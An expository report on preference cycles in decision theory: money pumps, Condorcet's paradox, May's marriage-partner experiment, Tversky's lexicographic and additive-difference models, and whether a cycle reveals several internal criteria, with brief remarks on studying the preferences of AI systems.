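# Preference cycles as evidence of several internal criteria

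## What a preference cycle is and why it might reveal several criteria

A preference cycle is a set of pairwise choices in which a chooser takes A over B, B over C, and then C over A. A cycle can include more options, but three is the minimum. The standard economic theory of choice rules cycles out, yet individuals and voting groups sometimes produce them. One old explanation for cycles in individuals, borrowed from the voting case, is that the chooser has several internal criteria. Each criterion ranks the options without a cycle, but combining them produces one. Other processes can also produce cycles, so it is hard to say what a cycle is evidence of.

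### Preference, transitivity and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent (a person or a group) ranks one thing above another. Liking coffee better than tea is a preference in this sense, but simply liking coffee is not.

Theorists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. It fails when someone cannot say, for instance, whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A cycle violates transitivity but not completeness. The agent has a definite answer for every pair, and the problem appears only when someone compares the answers.

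A utility function attaches a number u(X) to every option X, so that the agent prefers A to B exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). Economists once thought of this number as an amount of pleasure. In the sense that matters here it records order and nothing else, so doubling every score changes nothing. When the options are finite in number, anyone with complete and transitive preferences has such a function: give each option a score equal to the number of options that it matches or beats. In the other direction, one fixed score per option excludes cycles, and the proof takes two lines:

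- Taking A over B and B over C requires u(A) > u(B) > u(C), hence u(A) > u(C).
- Taking C over A requires u(C) > u(A), which contradicts the line above.

So a chooser who cycles without making mistakes is not choosing by comparing fixed scores for the options. The proof does not show how the chooser decides instead.

A preference cycle need not be foolish. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, to limit her intake. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

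### The money pump

Many philosophers and economists nevertheless hold that cyclic preferences are irrational, and their best-known argument is that such preferences cost money. Suppose the coffee drinker holds the cup with one lump. She accepts a trader's offer to swap it for three lumps, and then swaps the three for two. Finally he offers her one lump for the two, plus a fee, and she accepts if the fee is small enough. She has paid for the cup she started with, and the trader can begin again. Frank Ramsey sketched the basic idea in the 1920s. The main reply appeals to foresight. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) recounts Frederic Schick's objection that a person who sees what is in store for her can refuse a trade and stop the pump. If she knows the whole series of offers, she can reason backwards from the end. She would accept the last trade, so accepting the second means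 finishing with one lump and having paid the fee. She prefers three lumps to that, so she makes the first trade and stops.

A different order of offers avoids this reply. In what Gustafsson calls the upfront money pump, the trader starts by asking for the fee. If she pays, she keeps her one-lump cup and the dealing ends. If she declines, he offers two lumps for her cup, and the dealing ends if she accepts. If she declines that too, he offers three lumps. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would accept three lumps at the last stage. The middle stage is then a choice between two lumps and three, and she would take two. The opening stage is therefore a choice between one lump less the fee and two lumps, so she pays, although she could have kept her cup for nothing by refusing all three offers. Earlier pumps against far-sighted choosers had a weakness, because they required the victim to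 keep trusting herself to choose rationally even after she had made an irrational move. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that this problem disappears when every move that backward reasoning recommends also ends the dealing.

Rabinowicz accepts that foresight does not protect someone with cyclic preferences from exploitation, but doubts that being exploitable proves anyone irrational. That dispute is about whether people ought to have cyclic preferences, and it has little bearing on what causes them. The money pump works on the coffee drinker because her preferences form a cycle, and it would work equally well on someone who had the same cycle for a different reason.

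### Condorcet's voters

The idea that a cycle might come from several consistent sources goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his work on voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes the smallest case, in which three voters rank three options. Voter 1 ranks them ABC, voter 2 BCA, and voter 3 CAB. They then vote on each pair.

| Pair | Voter 1 (ABC) | Voter 2 (BCA) | Voter 3 (CAB) | Result |
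|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

The group's majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's preferences are transitive, because a different pair of voters makes up each majority. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A.

Condorcet's own example, translated in *The French Connection* (Barnett, 2020), was less symmetrical. Of 60 voters, 23 put A first, 19 B and 18 C. All 23 of A's supporters placed B above C, 17 of B's supporters placed C above A, and 10 of C's supporters placed A above B. A therefore beat B by 33 to 27, B beat C by 42 to 18, and C beat A by 35 to 25. A cycle can thus occur even when the groups differ in size and some voters with the same first choice rank the other two options differently.

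Condorcet drew a different inference from cycles than later writers did. He thought that an election was a search for the correct choice, and he wrote that such contradictions could not arise "without indicating uncertainty in [the] opinions" of the voters. His remedy, at least for three candidates, was to discard the result with the smallest majority. In the example, that result is A over B. The remaining results put B above C and C above A, so B wins. On this view, a cycle is a sign of unreliable judgement about a question that has an answer. That is closer to random error than to a clash of firm standards, so one of the main alternatives to the several-criteria reading is as old as the paradox.

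Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that, with three or more options, no procedure can turn every possible collection of individual rankings into a group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, allowing no dictator, and settling each pair only by how people rank that pair. Majority voting meets the last three conditions, but it can produce cycles, so it doesn't always yield a group ranking.

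### From voters to criteria

A single person's choices can cycle in the same way if internal criteria take the place of the voters. A criterion here is an internal standard that by itself ranks all the options without cycles. Suppose a person has three criteria, with the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, applies all three to every choice, and takes whichever option most of them favour. The results will match the table above. This report examines the inference that, since a group of voters can cycle even though each voter is consistent, a person whose preferences cycle may have several consistent criteria.

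An example halfway between group and individual choice makes the step from one to the other look natural. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, imagine a novice who wants to buy a computer and consults several consumer guides, each of which ranks the models consistently. Having nothing else to go on, the novice follows the majority on each pair and may well end up in a cycle. The cycle comes from combining the guides' rankings, even though one person is choosing with one purpose. If the buyer's own concerns about price, speed and looks take the place of the guides, the case becomes an ordinary individual decision. May (1954) applies this reasoning to individuals in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, which reports cycles among students choosing between imaginary marriage partners. His theory predicts cycles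 where people judge by numerous criteria, and he concluded that in many economic situations no utility function reflects people's preferences even approximately.

The parallel has some mathematical support. Philosophers distinguish partial preferences, which concern one aspect of the options (the cost of a building, say, or its fire safety), from total preferences, which take everything into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences reports a 1986 theorem by Steedman and Krause, related to Arrow's theorem, that no rule for deriving total preferences from partial ones meets four plausible conditions and always yields a complete and transitive result. So someone's preferences may be complete and transitive on each aspect but incomplete or intransitive overall.

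Some psychologists object that people construct their total preferences when asked, influenced by context and wording, and that the partial preferences are often justifications made up afterwards. If they are right, a person who explains a cycle by citing price for one choice and looks for another hasn't shown that two criteria produced the choices. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that perhaps only choices cycle, not preferences, because a convenient rule for comparing options can hide a consistent underlying order. They concede that they know no way to discover preferences except through choices. Observers of people or machines likewise have only a record of choices and a guess about what produced it.

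### One goal or several drives

The question of whether a person has several internal criteria goes back to Plato, who, like Bishop Butler much later, compared conflict within a person to conflict among the citizens of a state. Economists have usually assumed instead, for simplicity, that each person has a single scale of better and worse. Cycles interest them because no such scale can fit a cycle.

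The question is newer for AI systems, where the answer affects how well we can predict their behaviour. If we know that a system pursues a single goal, and we know what the goal is, we can predict much of what it will do in untested situations. A system with several drives is harder to predict because its behaviour may depend on which drives a situation activates. Proponents of shard theory picture trained agents roughly this way. Language models are also convenient to study because an experimenter can offer a model the same pair of options hundreds of times in separate conversations.

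Philosophers disagree about whether machines have preferences. Some reserve the word for states of mind and say that machines merely behave in ways observers can interpret as choice. Functionalists attribute preferences to a human, animal or machine whenever the best theory of its behaviour requires them. On either view, one can ask whether one standard or several produced a machine's recorded choices.

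### What would make a cycle evidence

Condorcet's example proves that several consistent criteria can yield a cycle, but that is not enough to infer several criteria from a cycle. The inference depends on the ratio between how probable the cycle would be if the preferences came from a vote among several criteria and how probable it would be under some other explanation. The cycle supports the several-criteria reading only to the extent that rival explanations make it less likely, and if the two probabilities are equal, it favours neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* uses the name likelihoodism for the view that statisticians should report only such comparisons. Others would also weigh how plausible each explanation was beforehand, but they need the ratio too.

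There are five main alternatives to explaining a preference cycle by several internal criteria. A chooser may, as a shortcut, count which option is ahead on more of the features on display, without applying any lasting standards. A single evaluator may score pairs instead of individual options. For example, Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that a gambler who wants only to win his bet can rightly back runner A against B, B against C and C against A if those are the favourites in three separate races. A chooser may also attend more to whichever option looks better at each moment of the decision, which would distort the comparison differently for different pairs. Plain error may flip an answer, and *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), a review of more than twenty studies of people and animals, argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was still lacking. Finally, the way the questions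 are asked may produce the pattern, for example when a chooser leans towards the option named first.

Three options form three pairs, and there are eight possible patterns of choices across those pairs, two of which are cycles. A chooser who tosses a fair coin for each pair therefore cycles one time in four. A chooser with three criteria that decide each pair by majority vote cycles less often. If each criterion is equally likely to rank the options in any of the six possible orders, only 12 of the 216 combinations of orders produce a cycle, or one in eighteen. On these assumptions, a single observed cycle is four and a half times as probable from the coin-tosser as from the chooser with three criteria, so it is evidence against several criteria if coin-tossing is the only alternative.

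Repeating the questions can help distinguish fixed criteria from coin-tossing. Fixed criteria return the same cycle every time, while a coin-tosser repeats a given pattern with probability one in eight. The probability of getting two identical cycles in a row is therefore 1 in 18 with fixed criteria and 1 in 32 with coin-tossing, which slightly favours the criteria. For three identical cycles, the probabilities are 1 in 18 and 1 in 256, which favours the criteria by about fourteen to one. These figures assume that criteria are random orders and that the alternative is tossing coins. Neither assumption is realistic, and others would change the figures a good deal. Repetition also helps rule out only error, because an evaluator that compares pairs by a fixed rule returns the same cycle every time, as does a chooser who always counts attributes in the same way.

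## How comparing options attribute by attribute produces cycles

Kenneth May, a mathematician at Carleton College, was one of the first reviewers of Arrow's 1951 book on voting. He suspected that people who compare options two at a time, picking the one that is better on more attributes, would cycle as Condorcet's voters do. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes how May tested this idea.

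### May's marriage partners

May offered 62 college students three imaginary marriage partners, here called A, B and C, who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth.

| Attribute | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | best | middle | worst | ABC |
| Looks | worst | best | middle | BCA |
| Wealth | middle | worst | best | CAB |

The three criteria rank the partners in the same orders as Condorcet's three voters. Students saw the partners two at a time, on separate occasions, and had to pick one; ties were not allowed. Seventeen of them, or 27%, chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. According to *Pairwise Normalization* (Landry and Webb, 2019), nobody gave the reverse cycle. May's explanation was that these students chose whichever partner was "superior in two out of three criteria". A is cleverer and richer than B, B is cleverer and better-looking than C, and C is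 better-looking and richer than A.

The ban on ties, which some later writers blamed for the cycles, doesn't explain the data well. It can force someone with otherwise transitive tastes into a cycle only if she is indifferent among all three partners, and then her guesses are equally likely to produce a cycle in either direction. The chance that 17 such cycles would all run in the direction May predicted is one in 131,072.

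The other 45 students are harder for his theory to explain, because if everyone had counted attributes, everyone would have cycled. Perhaps many of them cared about one attribute far more than the others. In a 1961 survey of the theory of consumption, the economist Hendrik Houthakker called the results "encouraging" for transitivity.

Arnold Rose, a sociologist at the University of Minnesota, argued in 1957 that most apparent cycles come from careless answers. As Moscati recounts, Rose asked 74 students which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, and asked again two months later. He recorded 341 cycles the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90% of the first set did not recur. The students judged only seriousness, and the design did not set one attribute against another. So the experiment is good evidence that carelessness produces cycles, but it hardly bears on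 whether counting attributes does. It does point to a weakness in May's experiment, which did not repeat its questions.

### Joint vote or alternation

We can tell whether a student combines her criteria or applies one at a time only if she makes each choice repeatedly. Suppose she has three criteria, which rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. If she decides by a majority vote of the criteria, she takes A over B every time, and likewise B over C and C over A. If she instead decides each choice by one criterion drawn at random, with each equally likely, she takes A over B two times in three, because two of the three criteria favour A. The same goes for the other pairs.

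| Choice | Joint vote | Alternation |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 2/3 |
| C over A | 1 | 2/3 |

The majority pattern is the same cycle in both columns. But the alternating student never weighs one criterion against another, and each of her choices follows a transitive ranking.

She will still produce cycles. If she picks a criterion at random for each question, she gives the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27, and the reverse cycle with probability 1/27. Among 62 such students, we would expect about 18 cycles in May's direction and about two in reverse. May found 17 in his direction and none in reverse, and the chance of seeing no reverse cycles would be about one in ten. His results therefore fit a class where everyone alternates between criteria about as well as one where 17 students choose by majority vote among their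 criteria and the other 45 do something else.

Repeating the questions would distinguish the joint voter from the alternating student. The joint voter gives the same cycle every time, while the student gives it five times in a row less than once in 400 attempts. The comparison can still work if the joint voter makes occasional mistakes. A joint voter who gets one answer in ten wrong makes each choice in the cycle with probability 0.9, and the three probabilities add up to 2.7. Under alternation the total can never exceed 2, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices. This limit is one half of the triangle inequality. If the student uses one criterion for a whole round of three questions, no round will contain a cycle, though each choice in the cycle will still occur 2/3 of the time over many rounds.

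Wang, He and He (2021), in *Transitive mate preferences*, did ask participants to choose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners, for short-term and for long-term relationships. They compared four transitive models of the choices with four that allow intransitive preferences, using Bayesian model selection, which penalises models flexible enough to fit almost anything. The transitive models did better overall, and individual participants rarely cycled. The best model was the most restrictive one, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices.

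That result counts against both the joint vote and the idea that people alternate between strongly conflicting criteria. Suppose a person chooses by intelligence 60% of the time, and by looks and wealth 20% each. With May's partners, she takes A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. Her majority choices don't form a cycle, but her choice rates violate strong stochastic transitivity. So people who choose this way should have fitted the winning model badly, even if they rarely cycled.

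The two experiments contradict each other only if the partners in the later one were as evenly opposed as May's. May had chosen the only arrangement of three attributes, apart from its mirror image, that guarantees a cycle under majority counting. Most sets of options don't have this arrangement.

### How often majority comparison should cycle

If three criteria each rank three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. For the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, each preference must appear in at least two of the three rankings to have a majority, for at least six appearances in total. A single ranking can contain at most two of these preferences, because all three together form a cycle. Each ranking must therefore contain exactly two, and each must omit a different one. Only the orders ABC, BCA and CAB do this, and there are six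 ways to assign them to the three criteria. The reverse cycle adds another six combinations.

More criteria make cycles somewhat more common:

| Number of random criteria | Chance of a cycle among three options |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 6.9% |
| 7 | 7.5% |
| 11 | 8.0% |
| very many | 8.8% |

The limit comes from the normal distribution. Suppose each criterion scores +1 if it ranks A above B and −1 if it does not, with the same scoring for B over C and C over A. In a random ranking, any two of these scores have a correlation of −1/3, because a criterion that ranks A above B is less likely to rank B above C. When there are very many criteria, the three totals follow a joint normal distribution with the same correlations. There is a cycle when all three totals have the same sign, which has a probability of 1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3), or about 0.088. Adding options also makes cycles more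 likely. With three criteria and four options, one combination of rankings in nine has no option that beats all the others, which is possible only if there is a cycle.

I would not read much into the 8.8% figure, because it depends on an exact balance.

The six orders have to be equally likely. If ABC, BCA and CAB are even slightly more common than the other three, a cycle becomes practically certain as the number of criteria grows. If the criteria lean towards one overall ranking, cycles practically disappear.

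Criteria can rule out cycles without agreeing on a favourite. Someone choosing between flats in the city centre, a suburb and the country might have one criterion that favours the centre (a short commute), another that favours the country (quiet), and a third that favours somewhere in between. The criteria are single-peaked if each has an ideal distance from the centre and ranks flats lower the further they are from that ideal in either direction. In that case, none of them ranks the suburban flat last.

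This is enough to prevent a cycle. Any criterion that puts A above B must also put B above C, since B would otherwise be last, so it puts A above C. If most criteria rank A over B, those same criteria therefore rank A over C, which rules out the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. The same argument, starting from C over B, rules out the reverse cycle.

Full single-peakedness is demanding because it permits only 2^(m−1) of the m! possible orders of m options, as Feld and Grofman note in *Partial single peakedness*. That is two thirds of the orders for three options, but 13% for five and 1% for seven. They consider it practically unknown in politics for every voter to satisfy the condition over all the alternatives. Partial agreement still makes cycles less likely. If each of the two orders that put B last occurs 5% of the time, instead of the 17% expected when all six orders are equally likely,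 and the other four are equally likely, the chance of a cycle with three criteria falls from 5.6% to 3.0%.

Agreement of this kind may explain why another early experiment seemed to contradict May's. At the 1952 meeting where May presented his results, the economist Andreas Papandreou reported no evidence against transitivity. His 18 students chose between bundles of four tickets, such as three basketball games and one symphony concert, two of each, or one game and three concerts. According to Moscati, a test that allowed for random variation failed to reject transitivity in at least 704 of 810 cases. But the middle bundle is never last in number of games or in number of concerts, so majority counting could not produce a cycle from these options. May thought the question had become "Under what conditions does transitivity fail?"

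### Counting attributes as a shortcut

In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi imagines someone who compares three universities on research, teaching and external impact, and prefers whichever is ahead on most of these attributes. The person might care deeply about all three attributes, or might use them only because a league table lists them.

Some evidence suggests that the format of a choice affects whether people count attributes. In *The majority rule in individual decision making*, Zhang, Xiao and Hsee report four studies supporting their proposal that people are more likely to follow the majority of attributes, or of advisers, when something encourages them to compare the options one attribute at a time, and less likely when they first form an overall impression of each option. If changing the format can make people start or stop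 counting attributes, a cycle that depends on the counting is weak evidence about what the person values.

Counting is not even necessary. Landry and Webb start from a finding in neuroscience, that neurons tend to encode a quantity relative to others present, and build a model of choice from it. When someone compares x with y, the model gives x a score on each attribute equal to x's value divided by the sum of both values, and then adds the scores. Suppose three options have these values:

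| Option | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 | Plain total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The three options have equal totals. In the model, A scores 3/5 + 2/3 + 1/4 against B, or about 1.52, and B scores about 1.48. The other two comparisons use the same fractions, so B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Each winner has two small advantages and one large disadvantage, and dividing by the sum shrinks the large difference more than the two small ones combined.

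The margins are small, so a small change in the values can distinguish this process from counting attributes. Adding 0.2 to each of C's values makes C beat both other options in the model, which ends the cycle. Someone who counts attributes would still cycle, because B remains ahead of C on two of the three. Landry and Webb also ran an experiment with real incentives, in which people chose between vacation packages, and found a statistically significant tendency towards majority-type cycles, a tendency that both processes predict.

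### Using attributes in sequence

Some people compare options on the most important attribute and turn to the next only if the first doesn't decide the choice, so they never combine attributes. Bockenholt and colleagues describe a family of rules in which a person adds up the differences between two options, one attribute at a time, until the total reaches a critical value. If that value is low, she often stops after the first attribute or two, but if it is high, she adds up all of them.

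Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, analysed a rule of the second sort, the lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that the attributes are ranked by priority, like the letters of a word in a dictionary. "Semiorder" means that small differences on the leading attribute do not count. His example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, the employer hires the one with the higher score. Otherwise he hires the more experienced one.

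Suppose he has three applicants:

| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 |
| B | 122 | 4 |
| C | 124 | 2 |

- A and B differ by two points, so experience decides and he takes A.
- B and C also differ by two points, so he takes B.
- A and C differ by four points, so IQ decides and he takes C.

The threshold produces the cycle, because two IQ differences that are each too small to count add up to one that does. With a threshold below two points, he would decide every pair by IQ, and with a threshold of four or more, by experience. Either way, his choices would be transitive. The cycle doesn't come from a majority vote among attributes. The two attributes point in opposite directions, so a vote on any pair would be a tie, and B is in the middle on both, which also rules out majority cycles.

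The coffee drinker who cannot taste a single lump of sugar follows the same rule, giving taste priority over sugar intake. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, names multiple criteria and imperfect discrimination as two conditions that give rise to intransitivity. The employer and the coffee drinker meet both conditions.

Unlike counting, which uses only which option is ahead on each attribute, the threshold rule also depends on how far apart the options are. If the IQ scores were 120, 125 and 130, the employer would stop cycling, even though the applicants' ranks on both attributes would be the same as before. Tversky used closely spaced gambles to look for cycles of this kind, though *Risky decision making* points out that a mixture of transitive preferences could have produced the data he read as intransitive.

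A lexicographic semiorder cannot explain the choices of May's 17 students, provided that they all preferred more intelligence, looks and wealth to less. A student following this rule would pass over attributes, in order of priority, until reaching one on which at least two of the partners differed noticeably. The best and worst partners on that attribute differ most, so the student would notice that difference and choose the best over the worst. But in the students' cycle, the worst partner on each attribute beat the best one: C beat A despite being the least intelligent, A beat B despite being the plainest, and B beat C despite being the poorest. In every pair, the students let two one-rank advantages outweigh a two-rank disadvantage.

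## Why a weighted sum of criteria never cycles

Someone who counts the attributes on which each option is better ignores how much better it is. She could instead score every option on each criterion, multiply each score by a fixed weight for that criterion's importance, and add up the results. If she chooses by this total, her preferences never form a cycle, no matter how many criteria she has or how sharply they conflict.

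### The proof and an example

Write u₁(X), u₂(X) and so on for the scores of option X on each criterion, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights. The total for X is U(X) = w₁u₁(X) + w₂u₂(X) + … + wₙuₙ(X). She takes A over B when U(A) − U(B) is positive. U gives each option one fixed score, which excludes cycles, because the differences around a loop always cancel:

[U(A) − U(B)] + [U(B) − U(C)] + [U(C) − U(A)] = 0

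A cycle would need all three differences to be positive. Longer loops cancel in the same way.

Suppose she is choosing between three jobs and scores them out of ten:

| Job | Pay | Interest | Commute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |

The three criteria rank the jobs as Condorcet's voters did, so a majority vote among them would give the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. With equal weights, the totals put C first, A second and B last. The sum puts C above B, although B wins on two of the three criteria, because B is only one point ahead on each of pay and interest but six points behind on commute. If she counts pay double, A comes first with 26, followed by C with 24 and B with 21. Other weights may give other orders, but none gives a cycle.

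Someone who multiplies her scores together instead of adding them, or judges each job by its worst feature, also has one score per job, so her preferences won't cycle either.

### What this implies about the number of criteria

A person who cares only about pay never cycles, and neither does a person who adds up fifty criteria with fixed weights. The absence of cycles therefore favours neither explanation. It is only slight evidence against a majority vote among criteria, since three criteria with random orders produce no cycle 17 times out of 18.

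The total also meets the definition of a criterion, because it ranks all the options without cycles. Some neuroscientists think the brain computes such a total, which they call a common currency. If it does, whether the person has one criterion or several depends on whether we count the total or its inputs, and we can't decide that from her choices between pairs of options.

If someone's preferences form a cycle and she hasn't made a mistake, she isn't using a fixed weighted sum, however many criteria she has. So we can infer something about how she combines her criteria before we can infer anything about how many she has.

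### Weights that change with the pair

The proof holds only if the weights stay the same for every pair. Suppose B and C are both interesting jobs, and when she compares them she focuses on the work and gives the commute only a quarter of its usual weight. She uses equal weights for the other two pairs.

| Comparison | Pay | Interest | Commute | Equal weights | Commute at one quarter for B and C |
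|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 3 | −6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B minus C | 1 | 1 | −6 | −4 | 0.5 |
| C minus A | −4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

All three comparisons in the last column are positive, so her preferences now cycle. She still adds up weighted scores for every pair, and her scores for the jobs haven't changed. But the differences in commute no longer add up to zero around the loop, because one of them has shrunk.

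If the weights can change freely from pair to pair, they can produce any pattern of choices, provided that each option in a pair is ahead on at least one criterion, because enough weight on that criterion makes the option win. Since this explanation can fit any such pattern, a cycle gives it little support unless something independent of the choices determines how the weights change.

### Tversky's additive-difference model

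Tversky's additive-difference model ties the changes in weight to the sizes of the differences. The chooser compares x and y on each attribute in turn, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results:

v(x,y) = f₁(x₁ − y₁) + f₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ − yₙ)

She takes x when v is positive. Here x₁ is how much she values x on the first attribute, and each function f is continuous and increasing, with f(−d) = −f(d), so that an advantage for x is an equal disadvantage for y. If every f just multiplies the difference by a constant, the model reduces to a weighted sum. If an f is curved, a large difference may count for more or less than in proportion to its size.

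Of the three options from Landry and Webb's model, A scores 3, 2 and 1, B scores 2, 1 and 3, and C scores 1, 3 and 2. The table shows v when f leaves differences unchanged, takes their square roots, or squares them, keeping the original sign each time.

| Comparison | Differences | Unchanged | Square root | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 1, −2 | 0 | 0.59 | −2 |
| B and C | 1, −2, 1 | 0 | 0.59 | −2 |
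| C and A | −2, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.59 | −2 |

With square roots, two small advantages outweigh one large disadvantage, which gives the same cycle as majority counting. With squaring, the large disadvantage outweighs the two small advantages, which reverses the cycle, so B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. In both cases the chooser uses all the information about both options, without ignoring any attribute or switching from one attribute to another.

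Tversky proved exactly when the model is transitive:

- With one attribute, it always is.
- With two, it is transitive if and only if f₁(d) = f₂(td) for some positive number t.
- With three or more, it is transitive if and only if every f is linear.

The two-attribute condition means that the functions have the same shape once we measure the first attribute in suitable units. Then x beats y when f₂(t(x₁ − y₁)) is greater than f₂(y₂ − x₂). Since f₂ is increasing, this happens exactly when tx₁ + x₂ is greater than ty₁ + y₂, so the preference depends only on a weighted sum of the attributes. The employer who ignores small differences in IQ but not in experience violates this condition, because only his function for IQ is flat near zero.

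With a third attribute, the shape of the functions matters, and transitivity requires them to be linear. Options may differ on only two of the three attributes, so the functions must still share one shape, and after a change of units we can use a single f for all three. Suppose advantages of a and b on two attributes exactly offset a disadvantage of c on the third, so that f(a) + f(b) = f(c), and that a′ and b′ offset c′ in the same way. Transitivity applies to ties too, so a + a′ and b + b′ must together offset c + c′. This makes c a linear function of a and b, so c = pa + qb. If b is zero, c must equal a, so p is 1, and likewise q is 1. Therefore c = a + b and f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b), and the only continuous functions with this property are linear.

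The theorem implies that a curved f produces a cycle somewhere among the possible options, but a particular set of three may contain none. The jobs in the first example don't cycle under square roots or squares. *Transitivity in the small and in the large for states-additive SSB utilities* (1989) reports a similar limit for a related model of choice between lotteries, where transitive preferences must be linear if the set of lotteries is rich enough, but not otherwise. So an experimenter who finds no cycles among a few options can't conclude that the chooser uses a weighted sum.

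Tversky thought that people compare options one attribute at a time because it is easier. Judging how much two applicants differ in intelligence is simpler than judging the combined effect of intelligence and emotional stability. He also suggested that presentation matters, with voters more likely to form an overall score for each candidate when the candidates present all their views in turn, and more likely to compare them issue by issue when a campaign takes up the issues separately.

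He also gave an everyday example of how this can go wrong. A man means to buy the basic version of a car for $2,089. He adds power steering because the difference in price seems negligible, then a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, and carries on until the car costs $2,593. He gives each small difference in price too little weight, and once they add up to $504, he finds that he would rather have the basic car than pay for the extras.

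Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) include regret theory, an account of choice between gambles, in the same family of models.

The theorem has a further consequence when choices vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose a person is more likely to take x over y the higher v(x,y) is. Tversky showed that, with three or more attributes, if her choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, they must also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The weak condition says that if she takes A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she takes A over C at least half the time. The strong condition adds that she takes A over C at least as often as she takes A over B or B over C. Someone who meets the weak condition but not the strong one is therefore not choosing in this way, at least if the options are varied enough for the theorem to apply. In Wang, He and He's study of romantic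 partners, the strong condition fitted best, as expected if people use a weighted sum with some random error.

### What it costs to use only rankings

A weighted sum depends on how far apart the options are on each criterion, and on how much a point on one criterion is worth in points on another. If job B's commute score rose from 1 to 4, each criterion would still rank the three jobs in the same order, but B's total would go from 15 to 18 and exceed A's.

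Arrow's theorem applies to one person's criteria just as it does to voters. If she has only the ranking each criterion gives, she must break one of Arrow's conditions to be sure of an overall ranking. Some of these conditions may be easier for a person to give up than for a group. For example, Arrow rules out a dictator, which in her case would be a single criterion that always overrides the others. But someone who always puts her health first and considers other criteria only to break ties is not obviously unreasonable, and her preferences won't cycle.

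She could instead give each option two points for a first place and one for a second. This also yields one score per option, but it breaks another of the conditions, because the choice between A and B can then depend on C. If her two criteria rank the options ABC and BCA, B gets three points and A two. If they rank them ACB and BAC, A gets three and B two, although each criterion still ranks A and B in the same order. The method also requires her to consider all three options at once. If she awards points only to the two she is comparing, she is again taking a majority vote, and with Condorcet's three criteria she cycles.

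### Vetoes produce gaps

A chooser can also require unanimity. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and a colleague describe two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and will swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. The friends stand for subagents, parts of a single agent that each have their own utility function.

| Friend | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
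| John | sausage | pepperoni | mushroom | anchovy | plain cheese |
| David | sausage | anchovy | pepperoni | mushroom | plain cheese |

John and David will swap mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. If they already have anchovy or pepperoni, they keep it. These preferences contain no cycle, and this kind of veto can never create one, because each swap raises both utilities. A series of swaps that led back to the first pizza would have to make that pizza better than itself.

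The veto makes the pair's preferences incomplete. The pair is not indifferent where a preference is missing. If anchovy were exactly as good as both mushroom and pepperoni, those two would be equally good, but both friends prefer pepperoni. No utility function can represent the pair's preferences.

Condorcet's three criteria produce a cycle under majority voting. If each criterion has a veto, the chooser keeps whatever she already has, because the three never all agree on which of two options is better. An experiment could hide this by forcing her to choose between two options when she holds neither. If she tosses a coin whenever her criteria disagree, her choices across the three pairs will form a cycle one time in four. An experimenter could find the pairs she can't rank by giving her one option and offering to swap it for the other, then doing the same in reverse. If she refuses both swaps,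 even with a small bonus for swapping, she is not indifferent between the two.

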